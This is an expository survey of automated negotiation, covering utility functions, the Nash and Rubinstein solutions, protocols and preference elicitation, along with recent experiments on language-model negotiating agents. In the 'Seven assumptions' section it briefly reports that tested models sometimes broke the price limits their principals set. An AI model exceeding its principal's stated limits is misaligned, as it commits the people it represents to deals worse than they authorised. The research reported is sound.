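# Automated negotiation between software agents, and what changes when the agents are language models

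## What automated negotiation is and what the classical research assumed

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that deals with software agents reaching agreements on behalf of people or firms, called their principals, whose interests partly conflict. *What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014) lists applications beyond price bargaining, including balancing the load on an electrical grid, finding parking spaces, routing telephone calls and determining which Mars rover is better equipped for a task. Until a few years ago, nearly all negotiating agents were classical agents, which make decisions using a programmed strategy or a model trained on structured offers. In an LLM agent, a large language model produces the offers and the accompanying messages.

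In this field, a negotiation involves two parties, sometimes more, who have to settle one or more issues, such as price or delivery date. An offer usually proposes a value for every issue at once. Most commonly, the parties take turns, and whoever receives an offer accepts it, makes a counter-offer or walks away. Both sides know which agreements are possible, but each side's preferences among them are private. The negotiation also has a deadline, set in rounds or clock time, after which no deal is possible.

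A negotiation protocol is the set of rules that determine who may send which message when, and what counts as an agreement. An agent's strategy is how it chooses its moves within those rules. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare the protocol to the rules of chess and the strategy to the way a player picks the next move.

### A repair contract

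Suppose a firm needs a machine repaired and sends an agent to negotiate with a repair shop's agent. They negotiate two issues, price and delivery. The buyer values the repair at 100 with slow delivery and at 130 with fast delivery. The job costs the seller 60 if slow and 70 if fast. The agents have ten rounds, and neither knows the other's figures.

A utility function gives each possible agreement a number that measures how good it is for one party. Utility here is in money, so the buyer's utility is value minus price, the seller's is price minus cost, and both are zero if there is no deal. The buyer's reservation price is the most it will pay, and the seller's is the least it will accept. The zone of possible agreement is the range between these two prices, where a deal leaves both parties at least as well off as no deal. The surplus is the total gain a deal creates over no deal.

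| | Slow delivery | Fast delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's reservation price | 100 | 130 |
| Seller's reservation price | 60 | 70 |
| Zone of possible agreement | 60 to 100 | 70 to 130 |
| Surplus | 40 | 60 |

The price divides the surplus between the two sides without changing its size. At a price of 115 for fast delivery, the buyer gains 15 and the seller 45, or 25% and 75% of the surplus. At 135 the buyer would lose 5, and an agent that accepted would violate individual rationality, the requirement never to agree to a deal that is worse for one's principal than no deal. Sometimes that requirement rules out every deal. If the repair were worth only 50 slow and 65 fast to the buyer, no price would suit both sides, and the right result would be an impasse. An agent has to work out from the offers whether an acceptable deal exists. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private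 Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) designed their test for language models so that about 35% of the scenarios had no zone of agreement.

Delivery matters because changing it can benefit both sides. If any slow deal is switched to fast delivery at a price 20 higher, the buyer gets 30 more in value and pays 20 more, while the seller receives 20 more and spends 10 more, so each is better off by 10. Any price increase strictly between 10 and 30 would also leave both better off. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off. So no slow deal is efficient, but every fast deal priced between 70 and 130 is. Two agents that negotiate only the price of slow delivery can each bargain hard, settle at 80, and still miss a third of the 60 they could have gained together.

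With more issues, researchers usually write the utility function as a weighted sum. Baarslag gives the standard form:

u(ω) = w₁·e₁(ω₁) + … + wₙ·eₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is a complete agreement, eᵢ rates the value chosen for issue i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If prices can run from 60 to 130 and each issue is rated from 0 to 1, the buyer in the example has a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery. The worst possible deal (slow at 130) then scores 0, the best (fast at 60) scores 1, and no deal scores 0.3. The score for no deal is the reservation value, which replaces the reservation price when there are several issues. The seller's weights over the same range are 0.875 and 0.125. The joint gain is possible because the seller cares less about delivery, relative to price, than the buyer does. The weighted sum is quick to compute, but it cannot express dependence between issues. For example,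 a more complicated function is needed for a buyer who values fast delivery only if it comes with a warranty.

Utilities can also depend on time. A discount factor d is a number below 1 that multiplies a deal's value for each round of delay, so a deal worth u is worth u·dᵗ after t rounds. With d = 0.9, a fast deal that creates 60 in round one creates only about 39 in round five, less than the 40 the parties would have got from an inefficient slow deal at the start. A higher discount factor means more patience. Baarslag points out that without either discounting or a deadline, neither side ever has a reason to accept.

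### The Nash bargaining solution

None of this settles how the parties should divide the 60. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the classic answer. It idealises the parties as two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. The paper sets out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proves that only one settlement meets them, without modelling any offers or replies. No other available deal may be better for both parties. If the situation is symmetric, the parties must gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a set of options, they should still choose it after other options are removed. The units used to measure each person's utility must not affect the outcome.

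The only settlement left is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal. For fast delivery at price p, the product is (130 − p)(p − 70). Its derivative, 200 − 2p, is zero at p = 100, where each side gains 30 and the product is 900. In the best slow deal, at a price of 80, each side gains 20 and the product is 400, so the Nash bargaining solution of the repair contract is fast delivery at 100.

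The equal split depends on the bargainers being able to pay each other in money. Nash shows that they then make the same money profit, provided money measures utility well enough. In the paper's other example, Bill and Jack can only swap belongings, and in the solution Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but their utility scales have no common unit, so it makes no sense to ask whether the split is equal.

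Critics can object to the condition about shrinking sets. Suppose the buyer's firm forbids any payment above 110. Fast at 100 is still available, so Nash's solution does not change, even though the most the seller could gain has dropped from 60 to 40. A rival rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which here means 36 for the buyer and 24 for the seller, at a price of 94. The efficiency condition matters less than it seems. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing it with individual rationality gives the same result.

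An agent cannot compute any of these points during a negotiation because it sees only its own utility function. The researcher, who wrote both functions, can use the points afterwards to measure how far the outcome was from an efficient or an even deal.

### From game theory to language models

Computer scientists took up the subject around 1980. Baarslag's examples of early work include Reid Smith's Contract Net Protocol, in which computers bid for tasks, and Katia Sycara's Persuader, a program for labour disputes. Meanwhile, economists had begun to analyse the bargaining process itself, most influentially in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin combined the two lines of work in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*, which grew out of research on multi-agent systems at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. They wanted to design the rules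 under which machines built by rival companies would interact. In game theory, a player fixes a complete plan before the game and then follows it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein grant that this describes people poorly, but they think it "quite appropriate for computers", which run on instructions written in advance.

In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab presented Kasbah, an online consumer marketplace. A user gave an agent a target price, a limit and a date, and the agent haggled with other users' agents.

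*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) set out a framework for the field that later authors still use. It describes negotiation as a search. Each agent has a region of agreements it would accept, and the agents propose possible agreements until one falls inside both regions or the protocol ends the search. The paper sorts the search methods into three schools.

Game theorists study what a perfectly rational agent would do, and the strength of their approach is that it yields proofs. Jennings and colleagues cite a protocol in which both agents make offers simultaneously in each round, and each must either repeat its previous offer or concede by making one that is worse for itself. If the agent with more to lose from a breakdown always makes the smallest concession that leaves the other agent with more to lose, the final deal is provably Pareto efficient. The example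 also shows weaknesses of the approach, since an agent can profit by deviating at the last step, and the number of calculations needed to find the right concession grows exponentially. Game theorists also tend to assume that the agents know every possible deal and what each is worth to both sides, which in the repair contract would mean that the buyer knew the seller's costs.

Heuristic methods give up optimality so that they can run in reasonable time with the information an agent would realistically have. A designer might program the buyer's agent to open at 75 for fast delivery and raise its offer along a curve as the rounds run out. The designer can rarely prove how well this strategy will do and has to test it by simulation. The deals it reaches are often not the best available.

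In argumentation-based negotiation, agents exchange reasons as well as proposals. The seller's agent might point out that a slow repair leaves the machine idle for another week. If the buyer had overlooked this, fast delivery might now be worth 140 to it, which would widen the zone of agreement. Agents can also make threats, promise rewards and introduce new issues. This adds complexity, since agents must build arguments, judge them and decide how far to trust them, so Jennings and colleagues expected that agents able to argue would "only ever represent a small, though important, class".

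The forecast held for two decades. The heuristic school dominated, helped from 2010 by an annual contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, and its systems worked in what Bergemann and colleagues call "language-free environments". Neural networks that negotiated in sentences appeared in research from 2017, but they still relied on stock phrases or separate modules. Large language models then removed the technical obstacle, because they can argue without anyone designing an argumentation protocol for them. It is now harder to get an LLM agent to bargain well with numbers than to get it to argue.

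### The three parts of a classical agent

By the early 2010s the competition had produced dozens of agents, and researchers could rank them but not explain why one beat another. An agent might estimate its opponent's preferences very well and still finish badly because it conceded too fast. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues proposed the BOA architecture, which divides an agent's strategy into three parts. The bidding strategy uses the history of offers to choose the next one, the opponent model estimates how much any given offer is worth to the other side, and the acceptance condition determines whether to accept the offer on the table.

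One turn by the buyer's agent in the repair example shows how the parts work together. The seller has just offered fast delivery at 105, which would gain the buyer 25.

1. The agent adds this offer to its record and updates its opponent model. The seller's offers so far suggest that it charges little extra for speed.
2. The bidding strategy sets a target for this round, say a gain of 35, and collects the offers that meet it: slow at 65 and fast at 95.
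3. The opponent model rates both from the seller's side. Fast at 95 looks much better for the seller (in truth it yields 25, against 5 for slow at 65), so the agent prepares that offer.
4. The acceptance condition compares the 25 on the table with the 35 in the prepared offer, refuses, and the prepared offer goes out. Had the seller asked for 93, the agent would have accepted.

The agent prepares its next offer before deciding whether to accept the seller's, because many acceptance rules require comparing the two.

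Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt most of the competition agents of 2010 to 2012 in this form and checked that the copies behaved like the originals. The form fit the agents well but not perfectly, because some shared variables between bidding and accepting, and a few used opponent models that could not estimate the utility of an arbitrary offer. Rebuilding the agents this way made their parts interchangeable. Of 19 agents, 16 improved when the researchers gave them better parts from elsewhere, and one rose from twelfth place to fourth. A better acceptance condition often helped more than a better opponent model.

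This scheme is still in use. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) calls it a common framework for building agents, and *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a recent competition agent under the same three headings. An LLM agent doesn't have these separate parts unless its builder adds them. In Bergemann and colleagues' system, the model reasons privately each turn, then issues commands such as "make offer" or "send message". It estimates the opponent's position, chooses a price and decides whether to accept in the same stream of text.

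### Seven assumptions

Classical agents could be this tidy because researchers made many assumptions about them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein stated some of theirs, while other assumptions went unstated but were true of any program written at the time.

1. *The principal's preferences arrive as a utility function.* Nash derived such a function from a few conditions, among them that a person can rank any two prospects and does so consistently. Jennings and colleagues doubted that people can do this once there are several issues, and in 2001 they found "virtually no work" on how a user might instruct an agent.

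2. *Every message is a well-formed offer, an acceptance or an exit.* A classical agent cannot be vague. In free text, as Bergemann and colleagues note, a price may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Their remedy was to separate offers from conversation.

3. *The agent keeps its numeric limits.* In a classical agent a comparison in the code stops the buyer at 130, however long the seller pushes. An LLM agent has the limit as a sentence in its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues, who tested five models released by 2025, found that each broke its own limit in under 1% of the negotiations where a good deal existed. Sellers were more prone to do so where none did.

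4. *What the agent believes about the other side feeds into its offers.* The BOA architecture guarantees this, because the opponent model's estimates are an input to the bidding strategy. A language model can write a sound analysis of the seller's costs and then name a price that ignores it.

5. *Words cannot change how the receiver decides.* Outside the argumentation school, agents had no means of reading anything except an offer. Even within it, designers fixed in advance what would count as a persuasive argument. For an LLM agent, the other side's messages are part of the text from which it produces its next move.

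6. *The agent has no bargaining habits of its own.* Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build agents to maximise expected utility, so that an agent would take a 51% chance of $100 over a certain $50. Whatever style the agent has, somebody chose it. The five models in the test of Bergemann and colleagues worked from the same instruction template and still bargained differently, some opening high and holding out while others gave way quickly. The researchers trace many of the failures of such models to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness.

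7. *Deals are binding.* Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents keep their public commitments and that someone can monitor and, if necessary, enforce them. In the protocol that Jennings and colleagues used, agents are "fully committed to their utterances". If the seller's agent promises fast delivery at 100, the theory treats the machine as good as repaired.

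## Telling the agent what its principal wants

The buyer's agent in the repair contract began with two figures, 100 for a slow repair and 130 for a fast one. Few buyers have such figures ready, and a classical agent cannot start without them.

### Weights and ratings

The principal's preferences are usually given to the agent as a weighted sum, as in the repair example. This is also called an additive utility function, and it multiplies each issue's rating by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the repair contract gains a third issue, a one-year warranty, for which the buyer would pay 25 more. Prices can still run from 60 to 130. To find the weights, the buyer states how much it is worth to move each issue from its worst value to its best: 70 for price, 30 for delivery and 25 for the warranty. Dividing each figure by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, and the agent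 can then score any deal.

| Deal | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no warranty, at 100 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fast, no warranty, at 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Slow, with warranty, at 95 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Fast, with warranty, at 115 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The deal in the top row leaves the buyer as well off as no deal would, so 0.24 is the reservation value. The two deals that score 0.48 are equally good for the buyer, so the agent can propose whichever the seller prefers.

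The weights depend on the ranges as well as on the buyer's tastes. If prices could only run from 80 to 120, the weight on price would fall from 0.56 to 0.42, even though the buyer's tastes had not changed. A principal who says that price matters most has therefore told the agent very little until someone adds how far the price could move. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber showed in 1993 that when the range of an issue changes, people adjust their weights too little or not at all.

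A worse problem arises when issues depend on each other. Suppose the buyer distrusts rushed work and would pay the extra 30 for speed only if the repair came with a warranty. A fast repair without a warranty is then worth 100, the same as a slow one. An agent using the weights above would accept that repair at 115 and record a gain of 15, while the buyer would lose 15. The deal would pass the agent's check for individual rationality even though it is worse for the buyer than no deal. No other weights would fix this, because a weighted sum adds the same amount for speed whether or not there is a warranty.

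The designer can merge delivery and warranty into a single issue with four values and rate each combination separately. The number of ratings grows quickly as more issues are merged. For ten issues with five possible values each, a weighted sum needs 50 ratings and 10 weights, while a full table of deals needs 9,765,625 ratings. So it makes sense to merge only issues the principal knows are connected.

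### What a question is worth

Getting these numbers from a person is called preference elicitation. It takes time and patience, so an agent should ask a question only if the answer might change what it does.

Suppose the agent does not know how much extra the buyer would pay for speed, and considers 10 and 50 equally likely. The seller will do a slow repair for 80 or a fast one for 105, neither with a warranty. The slow deal gains the buyer 20. The fast deal gains either 5 or 45, which averages 25, so if the agent doesn't ask, it should take the fast deal. If it asks first, it can switch to the slow deal when the answer is 10, which raises its expected gain to the average of 20 and 45, or 32.5. Asking therefore adds 7.5, and the agent should ask if the buyer would value avoiding the interruption at less than that. If the seller had wanted only 85 for the fast repair, asking would have added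 nothing, because the fast deal would have gained 25 or 65 and beaten the slow one either way.

With many possible deals, the agent also has to decide which of them to ask about. Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979, for a searcher who must pay to inspect an option before taking it. Each option of unknown worth X and inspection cost c gets an index z, the number for which

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

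The searcher inspects options in descending order of their index z, and stops once the best worth found so far is at least as high as every remaining index. If a question costs 2, the fast deal at 105 has an index of 41, because a half chance that it is worth 45, or 4 more than 41, gives an expected gain of 2, which equals the cost of asking. A deal that is certain to gain 25 has an index of only 23. The rule favours asking about deals that might turn out very well, even if their average worth is unremarkable. In 2015 Baarslag and Enrico Gerding adapted it to negotiation, where the worth of a deal also depends on whether the other side would agree to it.

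The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition took up the problem in 2019. Instead of a utility function, each agent received a ranking of a limited number of deals, and the organisers scored it by the full function, which it never saw. If that function is a weighted sum, every comparison narrows down the weights. Suppose the buyer ranks a slow repair with a warranty at 95 above a fast one without a warranty at 102. The prices rate 0.5 and 0.4, so

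0.5·w(price) + w(warranty) ≥ 0.4·w(price) + w(delivery)

which means that the weight on delivery exceeds the weight on the warranty by at most a tenth of the weight on price. A ranking of 20 deals gives 19 such inequalities, and the agent looks for weights that satisfy them all. In 2020 agents could also ask where another deal belonged in the ranking, at a cost that came off their final score.

The user in these contests was a program that answered from a complete utility function, so its answers were always definite and consistent. The contests tested whether agents could work with too few answers, but not whether they could cope with unreliable ones.

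### A conversation instead of a function

The principal of an LLM agent usually just describes what it wants. Someone types instructions or answers a model's interview questions, and the resulting text goes into the agent's prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace where each agent's instructions came from an interview, one participant asked for an agent that would haggle like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

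Most outcomes then have no numerical rating, but an LLM agent can still consider them. If the repair shop offers to lend the buyer a spare machine during a slow repair, the agent can make a reasonable guess at the loan's value from a description of the buyer's business. A classical agent has no rating for the idea and cannot consider it. However, nobody can look up the value the LLM agent places on the loan, and the agent may treat the same offer differently two rounds later. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who analyse markets with AI agents, expect such agents to make preferences easier to elicit. They also describe users as trading decision quality for saved effort, as when they give the agent only a short interview.

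Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much a short interview conveys about a person's preferences. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then negotiated for each person with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for each person to end up with a book that suited their taste. Participants also separately ranked ten books by interest, so that Anthropic could compare each person's ranking with their agent's.

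The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. If most of the mistakes concerned books that the person liked about equally, they did little harm. Even a perfect ranking would have given the agent less information than a utility function, because a ranking doesn't show how much more the person likes one book than the next. An agent needs to know this to decide whether to settle for a second choice or hold out for the first.

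Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants they represented. An agent that believes its person wants a thriller may negotiate well and get the best one available, but the trade is wasted if that person reads only history. In this kind of market, a longer interview would probably help more than a better haggling strategy. This is less clear for a supply contract, where the buyer's wishes are easier to state and there is much more money to haggle over.

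Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, and Project Deal had already found no effect from telling agents to bargain aggressively. However, an experiment involving a used car suggests that what people write does matter.

### One car, many authors

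Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), held the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its instructions. The agents negotiated over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide.

Each participant saw examples of good and bad prompts, then wrote a "strategic playbook" for a buying agent and another for a selling agent. The playbooks had to work for other prices too. Participants could run unlimited trial negotiations before submitting, and their agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. The bonus was the average surplus won in the two roles, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always took half of the surplus earned $2. A comparison group negotiated over the same car themselves, in real time, each person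 in one role. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers, reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 bargained for themselves.

The people writing the prompts all had the same facts and the same goal, to win as much surplus as possible. In notes on a talk that Imas gave about the experiment, Bronevetsky (2026) records that differences between individual prompt writers accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes. The other 27% came from the randomness of the model's output and the effects of particular pairings of prompts.

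The characteristics that Imas and colleagues measured in the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17% of the variation. Bronevetsky lists demographics, negotiation experience and behaviour in economic games as the strongest predictors. The text of the prompts, converted into lists of numbers called embeddings, explained 63%. These percentages overlap and cannot be added, because a person's characteristics affect the outcome through what the person writes.

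Gender was one of the measured characteristics. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained in person, but that women's selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come through the wording.

The traits that the researchers measured leave much of the variation between authors unexplained. The researchers suggest that part of it reflects "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. eLLMo attributes all of the unexplained variation to this skill, which goes too far, because chance and unmeasured traits also contribute. The task also requires only a narrow kind of skill. With a fixed $4,000 to divide, an author does well mostly by having an agent that is tougher than the others without causing too many impasses, and finding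 a trade that suits both sides earns nothing.

eLLMo reports that outcomes varied 16.5% more in negotiations between agents than in those between people, and that even splits fell from about 35% of deals to about 14%. Many people had expected delegation to make outcomes more alike, since everyone would be using the same few models. The increase in variance is modest, though, and Imas and colleagues describe the human spread only as "similar, if not smaller". The experiment is much better evidence that differences between people survive delegation than that delegation enlarges them.

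Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, which seems to contradict Project Swap. But a factor explains more of the variation in results when experimenters vary it more widely. Anthropic chose the alternative instructions for its reruns, while Imas and colleagues collected playbooks from hundreds of people with their own ideas about haggling. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a competition with 182,812 negotiations between agents prompted by 286 people. Vaccaro and colleagues, who ran it, also found that prompt strategy was a central driver of results.

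The experiments also measured different things. The researchers had fixed the car buyers' goal, so the agents had nothing to find out about their principals. Only the advice on how to bargain varied. In Project Swap, the agents had to learn what their principals wanted, and they learned only some of it. Someone who delegates a real purchase faces both problems. In the notes, Bronevetsky anticipates a much larger spread when principals also want different things, but suggests that the spread due to wording should shrink as developers train models specifically to negotiate.

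Imas and colleagues compare a prompt to an employment contract, which can never cover every contingency. An employee fills the gaps according to incentives that the employer at least partly understands, whereas a language model fills them according to whatever its training produced, which the principal cannot inspect. The researchers call the resulting risk "specification hazard". eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent told to get the best deal possible, which might treat this as a reason to avoid conflict or to close quickly. Trial runs help because the prompt's writer can see how the agent fills the gaps. They also give the writer more chances to shape the agent to their own idea of a good negotiation, so Imas and colleagues expected trial runs to tie the agent's behaviour more closely to the writer's traits.

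### When to write the function down

According to Bronevetsky's notes, the experiment's examples of bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall goals. This is nearly the opposite of classical practice. The experiment's advice may be sound for a playbook that has to work at many different prices, but a buyer who knows the repair is worth 130 gains nothing by keeping that figure from its own agent.

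Going further and writing a full utility function is worthwhile mainly when the principal will use it often. The question about speed was worth 7.5 in a single negotiation. A firm that buys 200 such repairs a year could gain up to 1,500 from the same answer, which pays for a good deal of someone's time. For a person who wants one book for the summer, the conversation is enough.

The agent also needs more information when more issues are open. If only the price is open, it mainly needs the reservation price, which a single sentence can state. If delivery and warranty are open too, it needs to know how much the buyer values each of them. It can tell that paying 20 more for fast delivery is a good trade if it knows that speed is worth 30 to the buyer, but not if it has only been told "We would prefer fast delivery."

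The principal and the builder also need a written function to check the result properly. Without one, neither can tell whether a deal covering several issues was better than no deal, and the agent's own report that it negotiated well is poor evidence. An approval limit on such a deal also needs a number if software outside the model is to enforce it.

A language model can help the principal produce the function by conducting the interview and drafting the table of weights and ratings, which the principal then corrects. To test the draft, the principal can choose between pairs of realistic deals and compare those choices with the function's scores, much as Anthropic did with the books. Twenty pairs are enough to expose a very bad draft, but they can't show that a mediocre one is better than chance, because coin flips would match at least 12 of the 20 choices about a quarter of the time. If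 the mismatches all involve fast repairs without a warranty, the principal has probably found two issues that should be merged into one.

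## Choosing the rules of the exchange

Before the buyer's agent can make an offer for the repair, someone has to choose the protocol. Two firms can agree on one themselves, but on a marketplace the operator sets it for every agent that joins. The choice affects how the agents divide the surplus and sometimes whether they reach a deal.

### Four protocols

| Protocol | What an agent may do | Deal | No deal | Suits |
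|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic concession | Both agents propose at once, and each either repeats its last offer or concedes | One agent's offer is at least as good for the other as the other's own | Neither concedes in a round | Two agents that know each other's utilities |
| Alternating offers | Accept, counter or leave, in turn | The receiver accepts | Someone leaves, or time runs out | Two agents with private preferences |
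| Stacked alternating offers | The same, in a fixed order around the table | All the others accept the latest offer | Someone leaves, or time runs out | Three or more parties to one joint deal |
| Contract net | A manager announces a task, and contractors bid once | The manager awards the task | No acceptable bid arrives in time | A well-defined task with many possible contractors |

Jennings and colleagues used the monotonic concession protocol to illustrate the game-theoretic school. Zlotkin and Rosenschein paired it with a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen for deciding who should concede. Suppose a buyer has offered 70 for a slow repair and the seller asks 95. Accepting the seller's price would cost the buyer 25 of the 30 it hopes to gain, or 83%. Accepting the buyer's price would cost the seller 25 of 35, or 71%. The seller has less reason to risk a breakdown, so it concedes just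 far enough to reverse the comparison, which in whole numbers means asking 89. Accepting the other's price would now cost the buyer 63% of its hoped-for gain and the seller 66%, so the buyer must concede next. If both keep to the rule, they meet at 80, the Nash bargaining solution for slow delivery.

To make these calculations, each agent needs the other's utility function. When there are several issues, the protocol can also fail to count an offer that benefits both agents as a concession. A buyer that moves from slow at 80 to fast at 95 raises its own gain from 20 to 35 and the seller's from 20 to 25, but this isn't a concession because the new offer is no worse for the buyer. Work on LLM agents still uses part of the idea. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between carriers and shippers in which software enforced monotonicity on the offers of nine language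 models. The software also gave each call to a model 90 seconds and allowed two retries before the agent forfeited the day.

Agents can alternate offers without knowing anything about the other side, because each only has to judge the current offer. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues extended the protocol to larger groups in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (2017). In their stacked alternating offers protocol, every other agent must accept an offer before it becomes a deal. For example, if an insurer is paying part of a repair bill, it also has to agree to the terms. The buyer proposes a fast repair at 100 and the shop accepts, but the insurer counters with a slow repair at 85. The shop's acceptance lapses, and the insurer's offer becomes a deal only if the buyer and the shop both accept it. Aydoğan and colleagues compared this with a protocol in which all the agents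 make offers and then vote on every offer. With the same kind of agents and a time limit, the stacked protocol did better.

Researchers have since applied voting rules to LLM agents too. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the agents vote on every proposal, and the first proposal to get the required number of votes becomes the agreement. If the vote need not be unanimous, a party can be bound by a deal it voted against.

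In Reid Smith's contract net, the buyer's agent would announce the repair to five shops, describing the job and giving a closing time. Each shop that wanted the work would send one bid, and the agent would award the job to the best bidder. There is no haggling, so the buyer relies on competition to keep the price down. Smith designed the protocol for computers that shared work on a common problem and had no reason to pad their bids. But a shop whose cost is 70 will bid more than that, and how much more depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

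The buyer's agent could also haggle with all five shops. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) reviewed 22 papers on such arrangements. If an acceptance binds immediately, the agent can't safely offer 90 to three shops, because all three might accept and the buyer needs only one repair. A third of the protocols therefore require the agent that made the offer to send a further message confirming the deal. About 40% let agents cancel a deal, which researchers call decommitment.

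Being able to cancel deals gives the agent in the middle an advantage. If the buyer needs both a repair and a crane for the same day, its agent can secure one of each and then keep looking for something cheaper. Designers usually offset this advantage with a penalty for cancelling. Florijn and colleagues note that free cancellation makes the agent's task easier, since no deal is then binding. They also warn that an agent built for one of these protocols is hard to use in another without changes.

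### Patience and the last offer

In alternating offers, an agent that rejects an offer has to wait for the next one. Rubinstein worked out what this delay does to the price when both sides know each other's reservation prices and discount factors and there is no deadline. Let x be the share of the surplus that the buyer gets when it proposes, and y the share that the seller gets when it proposes. The seller will accept anything worth at least as much as waiting one round for y, so the buyer offers it δ₂y and keeps the rest:

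x = 1 − δ₂y

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Here δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the other side's. If both are 0.9, the buyer's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. The buyer keeps 21.05 of the slow contract's surplus of 40, so it proposes a price of about 78.95, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller refused, it could ask for 81.05 in the next round, but the resulting gain of 21.05 would be worth only 18.95 now, the same as it gets by accepting. If the seller's discount factor is 0.8 instead, the buyer's share rises to 71% and the price falls to about 71.4.

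If both sides are equally patient, the advantage of going first shrinks as their patience grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first proposer gets 50.3%, and as the factor approaches 1, the result approaches Nash's even split.

Some evidence suggests that language models bargain in roughly this way. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggle with full knowledge of each other's limits. When the researchers varied the seller's cost, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as the formula requires. Agents whose prompts described them as busy and keen to close quickly behaved as if they had lower discount factors. But the researchers inferred the discount factors from the prices rather than assigning them, and a model that tended to settle at a fixed fraction of the surplus would have produced the same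 constant share.

In theory, a known deadline lets whoever makes the last offer demand nearly everything. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports negotiations with a known deadline and no discounting, in which each side knew the other's reservation price. With a limit of two messages, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or reject it. Sellers running on GPT-5.1 took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it.

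With a limit of six messages, the agent that opened also made the last offer, so in theory it should still have taken nearly everything. Grok 4.7 came close, with sellers getting 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they didn't. GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% and 32.6%, and several other models also moved toward an even split as the conversations got longer. A designer who wants a more even split without depending on the models to produce it can make the end unpredictable. In theory, a 10% chance that the negotiation breaks off after each round has the same effect as giving both sides a discount factor of 0.9.

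### Why good deals fail

Rubinstein's bargainers agree immediately because neither has private information. When reservation prices are private, some losses are unavoidable under any protocol. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one buyer and one seller whose possible values and costs overlap. No protocol can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost if both act in their own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money.

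Each side gains by misrepresenting its limit. A buyer willing to pay 100 would rather appear willing to pay only 80. This incentive would disappear if the buyer paid the seller's cost and the seller received the buyer's value, because neither could then improve its own price by exaggerating. For the slow repair, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 100, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 40.

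To see how much the two sides can lose this way, suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the buyer bids (2/3)v + 1/12 and the seller asks (2/3)c + 1/4, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 would bid 0.483 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 would ask 0.517, so they would miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

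The density of a gap of size d between value and cost is 1 − d, so the expected gain from all worthwhile trades is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, the expected gain from the trades that happen. The agents therefore get 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gain. They miss the 44% of worthwhile trades that have the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other protocol does better in this case.

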